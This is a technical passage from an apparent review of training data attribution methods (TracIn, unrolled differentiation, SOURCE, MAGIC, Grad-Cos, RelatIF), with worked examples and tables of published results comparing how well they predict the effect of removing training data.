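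This kernel isn't symmetric. Suppose the output gradients are (2, 0) at $x$ and (1, 1) at $x'$. Raising the output on $x$ by 1 raises the output on $x'$ by 0.5, but raising the output on $x'$ by 1 raises the output on $x$ by 1.

There are two natural ways to make the score symmetric. Dropping the denominator leaves the dot product (2 in this example), which is the neural tangent kernel. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine, here 0.71. The cosine squared equals the product of the two asymmetric values.

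For a network with several outputs, the neural tangent kernel $K$ is a matrix, and changing the outputs on $x$ by a vector $v$ changes the outputs on $x'$ by $K(x',x)\,K(x,x)^{-1}v$.

Charpiat and colleagues avoid loss gradients because their training labels are noisy. Late in training, the residuals in those gradients are mostly label noise that the network couldn't fit, so they point in random directions. But like other kernels without residuals, their kernel doesn't show whether training on an example lowered the test loss.

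### TracIn

Garima and colleagues extended the one-step calculation to a whole training run. In the ideal version of their method, TracIn, each step uses one training example, and that example gets credit for the fall in test loss during the step. These credits add up exactly to the total fall in test loss over the run.

Training normally uses batches. Because the batch gradient is an average of the examples' gradients, the first-order estimate of the change in loss during a step can be divided among the examples, although the actual change doesn't divide up naturally. In a batch of $b$ examples, example $i$ gets $\frac{1}{b}\eta\, g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_i$.

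Computing this for a new test case would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses only a few saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z_i,z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_c \eta_c\; g_{\text{test}}(\theta_c)\cdot g_i(\theta_c).$$

The sum treats each example as if training visited it exactly once between checkpoints, with a constant step size. It's essentially the path formula applied to the loss and sampled at a few points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

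Late checkpoints add little to the score because the gradients are tiny once the network fits its data. On the digits network, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the sum over all steps than scores from the final checkpoint did. Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily.

The main test of TracIn was finding mislabelled data. The researchers changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, trained a ResNet-56 (a deeper convolutional network than ResNet-9), and ranked the training images by self-influence. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions and for representer points. All three methods used only the last layer.

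That is good evidence for TracIn as a tool for cleaning data, but weak evidence for its scores between different examples. TracIn's self-influence is

$$\sum_c \eta_c\,\|g_i(\theta_c)\|^2,$$

so the test only checks whether mislabelled images have long gradients during training. A method could pass it and still be wrong about which training photographs affected the prediction for another photograph.

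### What a later step does to an earlier one

TracIn adds up the immediate effects of steps, but later steps can undo an earlier change or amplify it. Two steps are enough to see this. Let training take a step on example $i$ and then one on example $j$:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta\, g_i(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta\, g_j(\theta_1).$$

If training skips example $i$, the second step starts from $\theta_0$ and ends at $\theta_2' = \theta_0 - \eta\, g_j(\theta_0)$. Subtracting gives

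$$\theta_2' - \theta_2 = \eta\, g_i(\theta_0) - \eta\,\big[g_j(\theta_0) - g_j(\theta_1)\big].$$

The bracket is the missing term. Example $j$ has a different gradient when the step on $i$ hasn't happened, and to first order the difference is $H_j(\theta_0-\theta_1) = \eta H_j\, g_i(\theta_0)$, where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on $j$. Therefore

$$\theta_2' - \theta_2 \approx \eta\,(I - \eta H_j)\, g_i(\theta_0).$$

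In the one-parameter regression model, $f(x)=\theta x$, start at $\theta_0=0$ with a step size of 0.2. A step on (1, 2) moves the slope to 0.4, and a step on (2, 2) then moves it to 0.88. Without the first step, the second would have moved the slope from 0 to 0.8. The first step moved the slope by 0.4, but only 0.08 of that is left at the end, because $1-\eta H_j = 1 - 0.2\times4 = 0.2$. For a test case with $x=1$ and $y=1$, the results are:

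| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Fall in test loss during the first step | 0.3200 |
| TracIn's estimate for the first step | 0.4000 |
| Rise in final test loss if training skips the first step | 0.0128 |
| First-order estimate that includes the second step | 0.0096 |

TracIn's estimate is reasonable for the change that happened during the step, but about 30 times too large for the effect of removing the step. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticises TracIn for this gap between its sum and the leave-one-out effect.

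Garima and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is the worse target because it can give almost no credit to either of two near-identical examples, while TracIn gives credit to both. This is a fair reason to prefer TracIn for explaining how the test loss fell, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what deleting an example would do.

TracIn's formula also assumes plain gradient descent. With momentum, each step follows a running sum of past gradients, so an example's gradient keeps changing the parameters in later steps. If the running sum keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, only a tenth of that gradient's total contribution comes in the step where the example was used.

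Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and AdamW also change the direction of the step, because they divide each parameter's step by the typical recent size of its gradient. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 1), example A has gradient (1, 0), B has gradient (0, 2), and the typical sizes are 0.1 and 1. Grad-Dot scores A at 1 and B at 2. Dividing each example's gradient by the typical sizes changes the scores to 10 and 2, so A should rank first. Garima and colleagues note that the one-step formula should change with the optimiser, but expect the checkpoint formula to keep its form.

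### Unrolling the whole run

Unrolling applies the two-step correction to every later step. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, derived it for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches. If training uses example $i$ at step $t$ in a batch of $b$ examples and ends at step $T$, the estimated effect of leaving it out of that step is

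$$\frac{\eta_t}{b}\; g_{\text{test}}(\theta_T)^\top (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\; g_i(\theta_t),$$

where each $H$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. An example that appears several times gets the sum over its appearances. Multiplying out the matrices would be hopeless for a large network, but the calculation can run backwards with a single vector $u$:

1. During training, save the parameters, batch and step size at every step.
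2. Set $u$ to the test gradient at the end of training.
3. Go back one step at a time. At each step, add $\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,u\cdot g_i(\theta_t)$ to the score of every example in the batch, then replace $u$ with $u-\eta_tH_tu$.

In the two-step example, $u$ starts at −0.12 and shrinks to −0.024 after passing back through the second step. The first example's score is therefore $0.2\times(-0.024)\times(-2) = 0.0096$.

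Unlike influence functions, unrolling doesn't require training to reach a minimum or the Hessian to be invertible. It can also distinguish the effect of seeing an example early in training from the effect of seeing it late. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) estimates the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, which is the effect of removing an example from one training step while leaving every other batch unchanged.

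The main practical obstacle is storage. Saving the parameters of a million-parameter network at each of 10,000 training steps takes 40 gigabytes, at four bytes per number. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest model anyone had applied exact unrolling to by 2024 had 300,000 parameters.

The estimate can also become less accurate in long training runs. Hara and colleagues prove a bound on its error without assuming a convex loss, but the bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even when longer runs use smaller learning rates.

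### SOURCE

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduced a cheaper version, SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant on average within each one. The long product of matrices then turns into a short formula. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ steps of size $\eta$ multiplies an example's gradient by

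$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\eta\,(1-\eta\sigma)^k = \frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma)^K}{\sigma} \approx \frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

In steep directions this is close to $1/\sigma$, the factor in the influence function. In flat directions it is close to $\eta K$, because training hasn't had time to move the parameters any further. A damped inverse, $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, behaves in much the same way, so damping can also be interpreted as a limit on how long the model trained.

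Take the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 0.001, where A's gradient lies in the steep direction and B's in the flat one:

| $\eta K$ | A, one segment | A, damped inverse | B, one segment | B, damped inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 6.32 | 5.00 |
| 100,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 10.00 | 9.90 |

B's high score is justified only if training ran long enough, but an undamped influence function gives B a score of 10 even if training stopped after a hundred steps of size 0.1.

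Every later segment multiplies the effect by another $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. Suppose the model sees A and B only in the first segment, then trains on other data in the second, with $\eta K = 10$ in each segment. A's score drops to 0.00005 because the later training overwrites its effect along the steep direction, while B's stays at about 0.1. Influence functions don't include this factor, so they can't distinguish an early training stage from a later one.

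In the published tests, SOURCE used six checkpoints in three segments, with EK-FAC for the curvature. This takes about six times as much computing as EK-FAC influence functions, or three times as much in a variant that averages the parameters within each segment. With scores from a single training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on regression, image, text and language-modelling tasks. With scores averaged over ten models, it led on every task except CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9.

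SOURCE's gains were clearest where influence functions are least justified. On networks trained for only three epochs on data with corrupted labels or targets, influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had done better on fully trained networks, and SOURCE beat both. SOURCE also did well at attributing a network's final behaviour to the first dataset when the network was trained on one dataset and then another.

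When the retraining left out only one example, though, every method's correlation dropped sharply. A comparison with HYDRA, an earlier method that unrolls training with all the Hessians set to zero, suggested that an accurate Hessian matters.

### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the first derivative through the training run without approximating the curvature. It gives every training example a weight in the loss and differentiates the final test loss with respect to these weights. The backward pass covers the whole state of the optimiser, including momentum and Adam's running averages. To avoid storing every state, the REPLAY algorithm saves a number of states that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and recomputes the others when it needs them.

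The derivative is useful only if the result of training changes smoothly with the weights, so that doubling a small change in weight roughly doubles its effect. Ordinary training often isn't this smooth. Adam, for example, takes the square root of a running average, and the derivative of that root grows without limit as the average approaches zero. A small constant under the root prevents this. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that starting from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps is enough to make training smooth, but the scores then don't measure the effect of the data used in those steps.

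MAGIC also fixes the starting parameters and the order of the batches, so the retrained models differ only because of the missing data. It therefore predicts how one particular model would have changed without that data, whereas most methods are designed to predict the average over many random training runs.

MAGIC predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the training data almost perfectly. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, its LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions by training a small set of added weights, its LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, while TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. Its accuracy declined as the share of data removed rose to 20%, because a first derivative is only reliable for small changes.

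These numbers aren't comparable with an LDS computed from random halves of the data and several seeds. The MAGIC tests removed less data and had no random variation between runs, and the other methods were designed to predict an average over runs. Still, the result shows that a linear estimate can work in a deep network if it uses the right derivative.

Each test case needs its own backward pass, which takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, this took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. For thousands of test images, TRAK and EK-FAC are faster because they can reuse most of their computation.

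### Optimisers, learning rates and long runs

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured where the errors of unrolling come from. They separated errors from misdescribing the training procedure, errors from the first-order approximation, and numerical errors, which were small. For ground truth, they retrained the model with one example removed from one step.

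The largest error of the first kind came from the optimiser. Existing unrolling methods assume SGD, but most large models train with AdamW. Deng and colleagues derived a version that follows AdamW's momentum and rescaling, and compared its Spearman correlation with that of the SGD version. These are the results for the highest and lowest learning rates in three of their four settings:

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD version | AdamW version |
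|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the correct optimiser raised the correlation in every case. For the convolutional network at the highest learning rate, however, the correlation was still close to zero after rising sixfold.

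Part of the SGD version's error may have another cause, because it saves time by replacing each batch Hessian with the empirical Fisher matrix.

Once the score matched the optimiser used in training, most of the remaining error came from estimating how the parameters would change. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps left after the removal. When the removal was close to the end of training, the AdamW version of the score ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on the MNIST networks.

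A developer who uses these scores to choose training data during a run has to decide how many steps ahead to estimate each example's effect. A longer horizon includes more of that effect, but also more error. On a small MNIST network, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

### Language models learning arithmetic

MAGIC has no optimiser mismatch, but it is still a first-order estimate. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested it on much longer runs. They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families:

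- worked examples, which write out each step in the format of the test
- primitive facts, which are single operations such as 88 × 2 = 176
- verbal procedures, which describe the steps in English
- code traces, which carry them out as program assignments

The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test had 200 problems of the second kind, and the larger model learned to solve all of them.

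Scoring the 86M model's full run of 30,518 steps failed. The vector that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, its length would grow by a factor of about $10^{53}$ over the full run, but 32-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about $10^{38}$. As a result, 44.7% of the scores weren't finite.

Lee and colleagues then reran the calculation with a cap on the vector's length. All the scores became finite, but the LDS was 0.22 on one seed and 0.17 on another, which is indistinguishable from zero with 12 retrained models per seed. A cap also shrinks the scores from earlier steps relative to those from later ones, so it can't recover the true derivative.

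Short windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues started from a saved checkpoint of the 152M model, trained for 100 more steps, and scored only the text used in those steps. They checked the scores by retraining 48 times per window, each time leaving out 1% of the 512-token blocks.

| Stage at the start of the window | Test problems solved | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
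| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

The scores concern the loss on the test problems, which was already changing before the model could solve any of them. On the 86M model with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Larger batches also raised the LDS, and the experiments don't fully separate this effect from that of training for fewer steps. The number of steps can't explain everything, because Ilyas and Engstrom's ResNet-9 trained for 600 steps and MAGIC still predicted its behaviour well. How smoothly the training procedure responds to changes in the data probably matters too.

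Lee and colleagues also tried Grad-Dot at the checkpoint where each window started. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.10 on four windows of the 86M model, and it was 0.13 and 0.21 on two windows of the 152M model. MAGIC scored between 0.57 and 0.99 on the same retrained models. Grad-Dot's rankings looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, so inspecting the top results would not have exposed the problem. Grad-Dot ignores both AdamW's rescaling and the later steps, and the comparison doesn't show which omission lowered its scores more. Lee and colleagues planned to include SOURCE, but it exceeded their computing budget.

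MAGIC's rankings were accurate only for the run that produced them. Runs with different batch sizes, optimisers or damping produced rankings of the same blocks of text with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09, and rankings from different seeds agreed no better. A block that helped one model learn arithmetic was therefore no more likely than chance to be among the most helpful for another.

The patterns by family did carry over. While the model was learning, worked examples and primitive facts made up more than twice their expected share of the most helpful 5% of blocks. They were about equally over-represented among the most harmful 5%, so a large share of the top scores didn't mean that a family helped on balance.

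Lee and colleagues tested which families did help by removing each one in turn and training for eight epochs from the checkpoint where the skill first appeared. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after removing the same number of random blocks. It solved 126 without primitive facts, 139 without code traces and 144 without verbal procedures. Ranking the families by their share of the most helpful blocks gives the same order, although two rankings of four families would match by chance one time in 24. Worked examples were also the only family in the format of the test, so the model may have lost the answer format as well as the arithmetic when they were removed.

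## How dot products and cosines rank the same training examples

Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos use the same gradients but can rank different training examples first. For example, suppose the test gradient is (1, 0) and two training examples, A and B, have gradients (0.9, 0.1) and (2, 10).

| Example | Length of gradient | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| B | 10.20 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

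The dot product ranks B first and the cosine ranks A first. A's gradient points almost the same way as the test gradient. Most of B's gradient points in an unrelated direction, but it is so long that its component along the test gradient is still more than twice as large as A's. A small gradient step on B would lower the test loss more than a step on A, but would also change the network far more in ways unrelated to the test case.

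### When a long gradient wins

A dot product is the two lengths multiplied by the cosine. The length of the test gradient is the same for every training example, so B outranks A whenever

$$\|g_B\|\cos(g_{\text{test}},g_B) \;>\; \|g_A\|\cos(g_{\text{test}},g_A).$$

Here B's gradient is 11 times as long as A's, while A's cosine is only 5 times as high as B's, so B has the larger dot product. Hanawa and colleagues point out that if $\|g_B\|\cos(g_{\text{test}},g_B)$ is larger than $\|g_A\|$, B ranks higher even if A's gradient points exactly along the test gradient. An example with an extremely long gradient can therefore rank high with a cosine only slightly above zero. The same condition applies to influence functions and Fisher kernels, which are also dot products once the gradients are rescaled by curvature.

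Badly fitted examples have long gradients because every loss gradient contains the residual. If a three-class model gives an example's assigned label a probability of 0.98 and the other two labels 0.01 each, the residual has a length of 0.024. If it gives the assigned label 0.01 and one of the others 0.98, the length is 1.39, 57 times as much. Mislabelled photographs often resemble the second case, since training on the other photographs lowers the probability of the wrongly assigned label. Outliers are hard to fit for similar reasons, and unusually large feature values lengthen their gradients further. In convolutional and recurrent networks, gradients also add up over many positions or time steps, which can make them longer still.

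Hammoudeh and Lowd report that gradient lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude within one training set. They describe a "low-loss penalty", which makes examples that the model predicts confidently look uninfluential whatever the direction of their gradients. They therefore rescale every gradient in a score to length one, which turns Grad-Dot into Grad-Cos and TracIn into a weighted sum of cosines over checkpoints. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) explains that the test gradient's length doesn't affect the ranking at a single checkpoint, but without rescaling, a sum over checkpoints gives less weight to the stages of training where the test loss was already low. *Select or Project?* (2026) uses the cosine for language models so that long gradients don't dominate.

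### RelatIF

A training example with a long gradient can rank first for many different test cases. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) used influence functions to find the most helpful training example for each of 10,000 MNIST test images. With logistic regression, only 2,704 different training images ranked first, and the model gave their labels a mean probability of just 0.17. Barshan and colleagues think such examples are useful to a developer debugging a model, but unconvincing to a user who wants to know why it made a particular prediction.

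RelatIF (short for relative influence) therefore limits how much an example may change the model as a whole. Giving example $i$ extra weight $\varepsilon$ moves the parameters by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g_i$ and lowers the test loss by about $\varepsilon\, g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g_i$. If the parameters may move by at most a distance $\delta$, the largest allowed weight is $\delta/\|H^{-1}g_i\|$. The example that changes the test loss most within this limit is the one with the largest absolute value of

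$$\frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g_i}{\|H^{-1}g_i\|}.$$

Dividing the score by the length of the test gradient as well would leave the ranking unchanged and make the score the cosine between the test gradient and the parameter change.

A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of the distance that the parameters move. Its score is

$$\frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top F^{-1}g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^\top F^{-1}g_i}},$$

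which again ranks examples by a cosine, this time between gradients rescaled by $F^{-1/2}$. The denominator is the square root of self-influence, so the score marks down exactly the examples that Koh and Liang's method flags as possible labelling errors. Its square is the quantity that Khanna and colleagues' algorithm maximises when it picks one training example for one test case.

Both versions take curvature into account, which Grad-Cos ignores. Suppose the second direction in the example with A and B is 100 times as steep as the first:

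| Example | Influence score | Grad-Cos | RelatIF, limit on parameters | RelatIF, limit on losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.999 | 0.894 |

B's long component now lies in a direction where retraining would barely move the parameters. RelatIF still ranks A first, but only narrowly.

For a convolutional network with 24,234 parameters, RelatIF found far more varied and more typical training examples than influence functions did across the 10,000 test images.

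| Method | Different top examples, MNIST | Mean probability of their labels | Different top examples, CIFAR-10 | Mean probability of their labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 2,704 | 0.17 | 2,279 | 0.43 |
| RelatIF, limit on parameters | 8,582 | 0.93 | 8,264 | 0.92 |
| RelatIF, limit on losses | 8,776 | 0.94 | 8,336 | 0.93 |

Barshan and colleagues also retrained the MNIST model for each of 100 random test images, leaving out the training example that each method ranked highest. Removing the influence function's top example raised the loss on the test image by 0.0106 on average, and removing RelatIF's raised it by 0.0084 or 0.0086, depending on the version. The standard errors were between 0.0023 and 0.0028, so the difference between influence functions and RelatIF could be noise. Removing the training image closest in pixel values raised the loss by only 0.0048. But removing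 the influence function's top example moved the parameters about ten times as far as removing RelatIF's. So for this linear model, limiting an example's overall effect didn't clearly reduce its effect on the test image.

RelatIF's examples also look more relevant than those from influence functions. Barshan and colleagues trained a recurrent network to guess the language of a surname and asked why it classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. Influence functions returned Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Nasikan. RelatIF returned names with the same ending as Vasyukov, such as Gasyukov and Tsayukov. On the convolutional network, at most 5.6% of RelatIF's top examples were also among the nearest neighbours in pixel values, so it doesn't simply find the nearest inputs.

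### Three tests for explanation by resemblance

Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 scores as ways to explain a prediction by showing a similar training example. Five of them use gradients: the influence function, the Fisher kernel, Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos and the version of RelatIF that limits the change in losses. They used three tests:

1. The model randomization test ranks the training examples once with the trained network and once with a randomly initialised one. The two rankings should have a Spearman correlation near zero, since a score that gives the same ranking for both ignores what the network has learned.
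2. The identical class test checks whether the top training example has the label that the network predicted for the test case.
3. The identical subclass test randomly merges the classes of a dataset into two large ones and trains a network to tell only those two apart. If cats and frogs end up in the same merged class, the top training example for a cat must still be a cat.

Hanawa and colleagues used six datasets: two of images (MNIST and CIFAR-10), one of questions sorted into six types (TREC), one of news texts in four categories (AGNews), and two of numerical features (Vehicle, with four classes, and Segment, with seven). They trained each model on between 423 and 6,000 examples and repeated every test ten times with 500 test cases. The convolutional networks had six convolutional layers and 12,000 parameters. The recurrent networks were Bi-LSTMs, which read a sentence in both directions,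 with 20,000 to 27,000 parameters. The only large model was MobileNetV2, a convolutional network with 2.2 million parameters. They also trained a logistic regression on every dataset as a control.

These are the average success rates. The first nine scores compare raw inputs or the network's internal features instead of gradients.

| Score | Randomization | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
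| Distance, raw input | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance, last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Distance, all hidden layers | failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Cosine, raw input | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, raw input | failed | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
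| Dot product, all hidden layers | failed | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| RelatIF, limit on losses | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Grad-Dot | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Grad-Cos | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Passing the randomization test is weak evidence that a score is good. It shows that the ranking depends on the trained parameters, but fresh random numbers would pass too. An untrained network's ranking can also differ from the trained network's and still be of some use. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that scores computed from untrained networks did better than a random baseline.

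### The identical class test by architecture

The results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. In the next table, "chance" is one divided by the number of classes. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) gives this as the expected result of random scores when the classes are equally common. The last two columns show the influence function and the Fisher kernel with a cosine in place of the dot product.

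| Data and model | Chance | Influence function | Fisher kernel | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos | Influence, cosine | Fisher, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, logistic | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.10 | – | – | 0.26 | 0.99 | – | – |
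| CIFAR-10, logistic | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| TREC, Bi-LSTM | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| TREC, logistic | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| AGNews, Bi-LSTM | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| AGNews, logistic | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Vehicle, fully connected | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
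| Vehicle, logistic | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Segment, fully connected | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Segment, logistic | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Hanawa and colleagues left out the influence function and the Fisher kernel on MobileNetV2 because inverting the matrices would have taken too long.

The influence function does no better than chance on the CIFAR-10 convolutional network or the AGNews Bi-LSTM, so its somewhat higher success rates on text partly reflect the smaller number of classes. Grad-Dot does much better with logistic regression than with a network on the same images or text. In logistic regression, the length of an example's gradient is the length of its residual times the length of its input, and the residual's length is at most $\sqrt2$. A network's gradient also depends on how sensitive the outputs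 are to the parameters of every layer, which allows more extreme lengths.

On the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, very few training images had extremely long gradients. But the influence function, the Fisher kernel and Grad-Dot, unlike Grad-Cos, picked their top examples from these images, whatever the class of the test image. A stricter version of the test requires all of the top ten examples to have the predicted class. On this network, Grad-Cos passed it for 92% of the test images and Grad-Dot for 15%.

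Normalising raises the influence function's success rate from 0.29 to 0.99 on the TREC Bi-LSTM, but only from 0.10 to 0.12 on the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, so gradient length can't be the only problem. Convolution can't be the whole cause either, because the normalised influence function reaches 0.82 on the MNIST convolutional network and fails with logistic regression on CIFAR-10, where it reaches only 0.13.

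For logistic regression, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are equal, so the influence function and the Fisher kernel would give the same scores if both were computed exactly. Yet their normalised scores reach 0.13 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10, and their plain scores reach 0.86 and 0.24 on TREC. These differences must come from how the matrices were estimated, damped or inverted. The problem may be worst on CIFAR-10 because neighbouring pixels in photographs have similar values, which creates many nearly flat directions. The low success rates of the influence function and the Fisher kernel are therefore partly due to the particular computations used, and don't show how well the exact formulas would do.

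### How the residual gives away the class

Grad-Cos does so well on the identical class test mainly because of the labels. In a linear classifier with softmax outputs, the gradient for each class's weights is that class's entry of the residual $r$ times the input $x$. Multiplying two such gradients and dividing by their lengths gives

$$\cos(g_{\text{test}},g_i) = \cos(r_{\text{test}},r_i)\,\cos(x_{\text{test}},x_i).$$

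Hanawa and colleagues point out that a residual is never positive in the entry for its own label and never negative elsewhere. The residuals of two examples with the same label therefore have the same pattern of signs. Take the earlier test residual (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), where the first class is correct, and the same three training examples:

| Correct class | Training residual | Dot product | Cosine |
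|---|---|---|---|
| first | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.190 | 0.996 |
| second | (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) | −0.310 | −0.893 |
| first | (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.009 | 0.982 |

The well-fitted third example almost disappears under the dot product, but under the cosine it scores nearly as high as the first.

The residual cosine in fact separates the classes perfectly. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of $1-s$. The residual then has $-s$ in that entry, and its other entries add up to $s$, so its length is at most $\sqrt2\,s$. For two examples with the same label, the product of the two negative entries is $ss'$ and nothing else in the dot product is negative. Their cosine is therefore at least

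$$\frac{ss'}{\sqrt2\,s\cdot\sqrt2\,s'} = \frac12.$$

If the labels differ, only the classes that are neither example's label can add anything positive to the cosine. The entries for those classes account for at most $1/\sqrt2$ of each residual's length, so the cosine is at most ½. Apart from exact ties, ranking the training examples by this cosine alone would always pass the identical class test without comparing the images.

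In a deep network, the residuals don't separate as cleanly from the rest of the gradient. But Hanawa and colleagues sampled pairs of images on the CIFAR-10 convolutional network and found that the residual cosine was important there too.

A score of 1 for every training example with the predicted label and 0 for every other example would pass the identical class test, but it would not measure how the prediction would change after retraining. Retraining tests can control for this. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* removes the top-ranked examples, retrains the network, and checks whether it now misclassifies the test case. Its random baseline removes examples from the test case's own class, so a score based only on the label would do no better than the baseline.

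The identical subclass test is harder to pass this way. With only two merged classes, the residual cosine is always 1 or −1, so it can't distinguish a cat from a frog in the same merged class. Hanawa and colleagues confirmed that the residual cosine alone did about as well as chance. If the K original classes are equally common, a score that reliably finds the right merged class but picks a random example from it would succeed with probability 2/K.

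| Network | Merged class only | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos | Cosine, all hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| TREC, Bi-LSTM | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| AGNews, Bi-LSTM | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Vehicle, fully connected | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
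| Segment, fully connected | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Grad-Cos clearly depends on more than the label, but it has no advantage over feature similarity across these seven networks, where it averages 0.72 and the cosine of all hidden layers averages 0.74. Grad-Cos is slightly ahead in the published averages because those for gradient scores include logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and so can't be included in the hidden-layer averages. A different weakness of feature similarity is that an untrained network can give similar rankings. On MNIST, rankings by the cosine of all hidden layers had a correlation of 0.78 between the trained and untrained networks.

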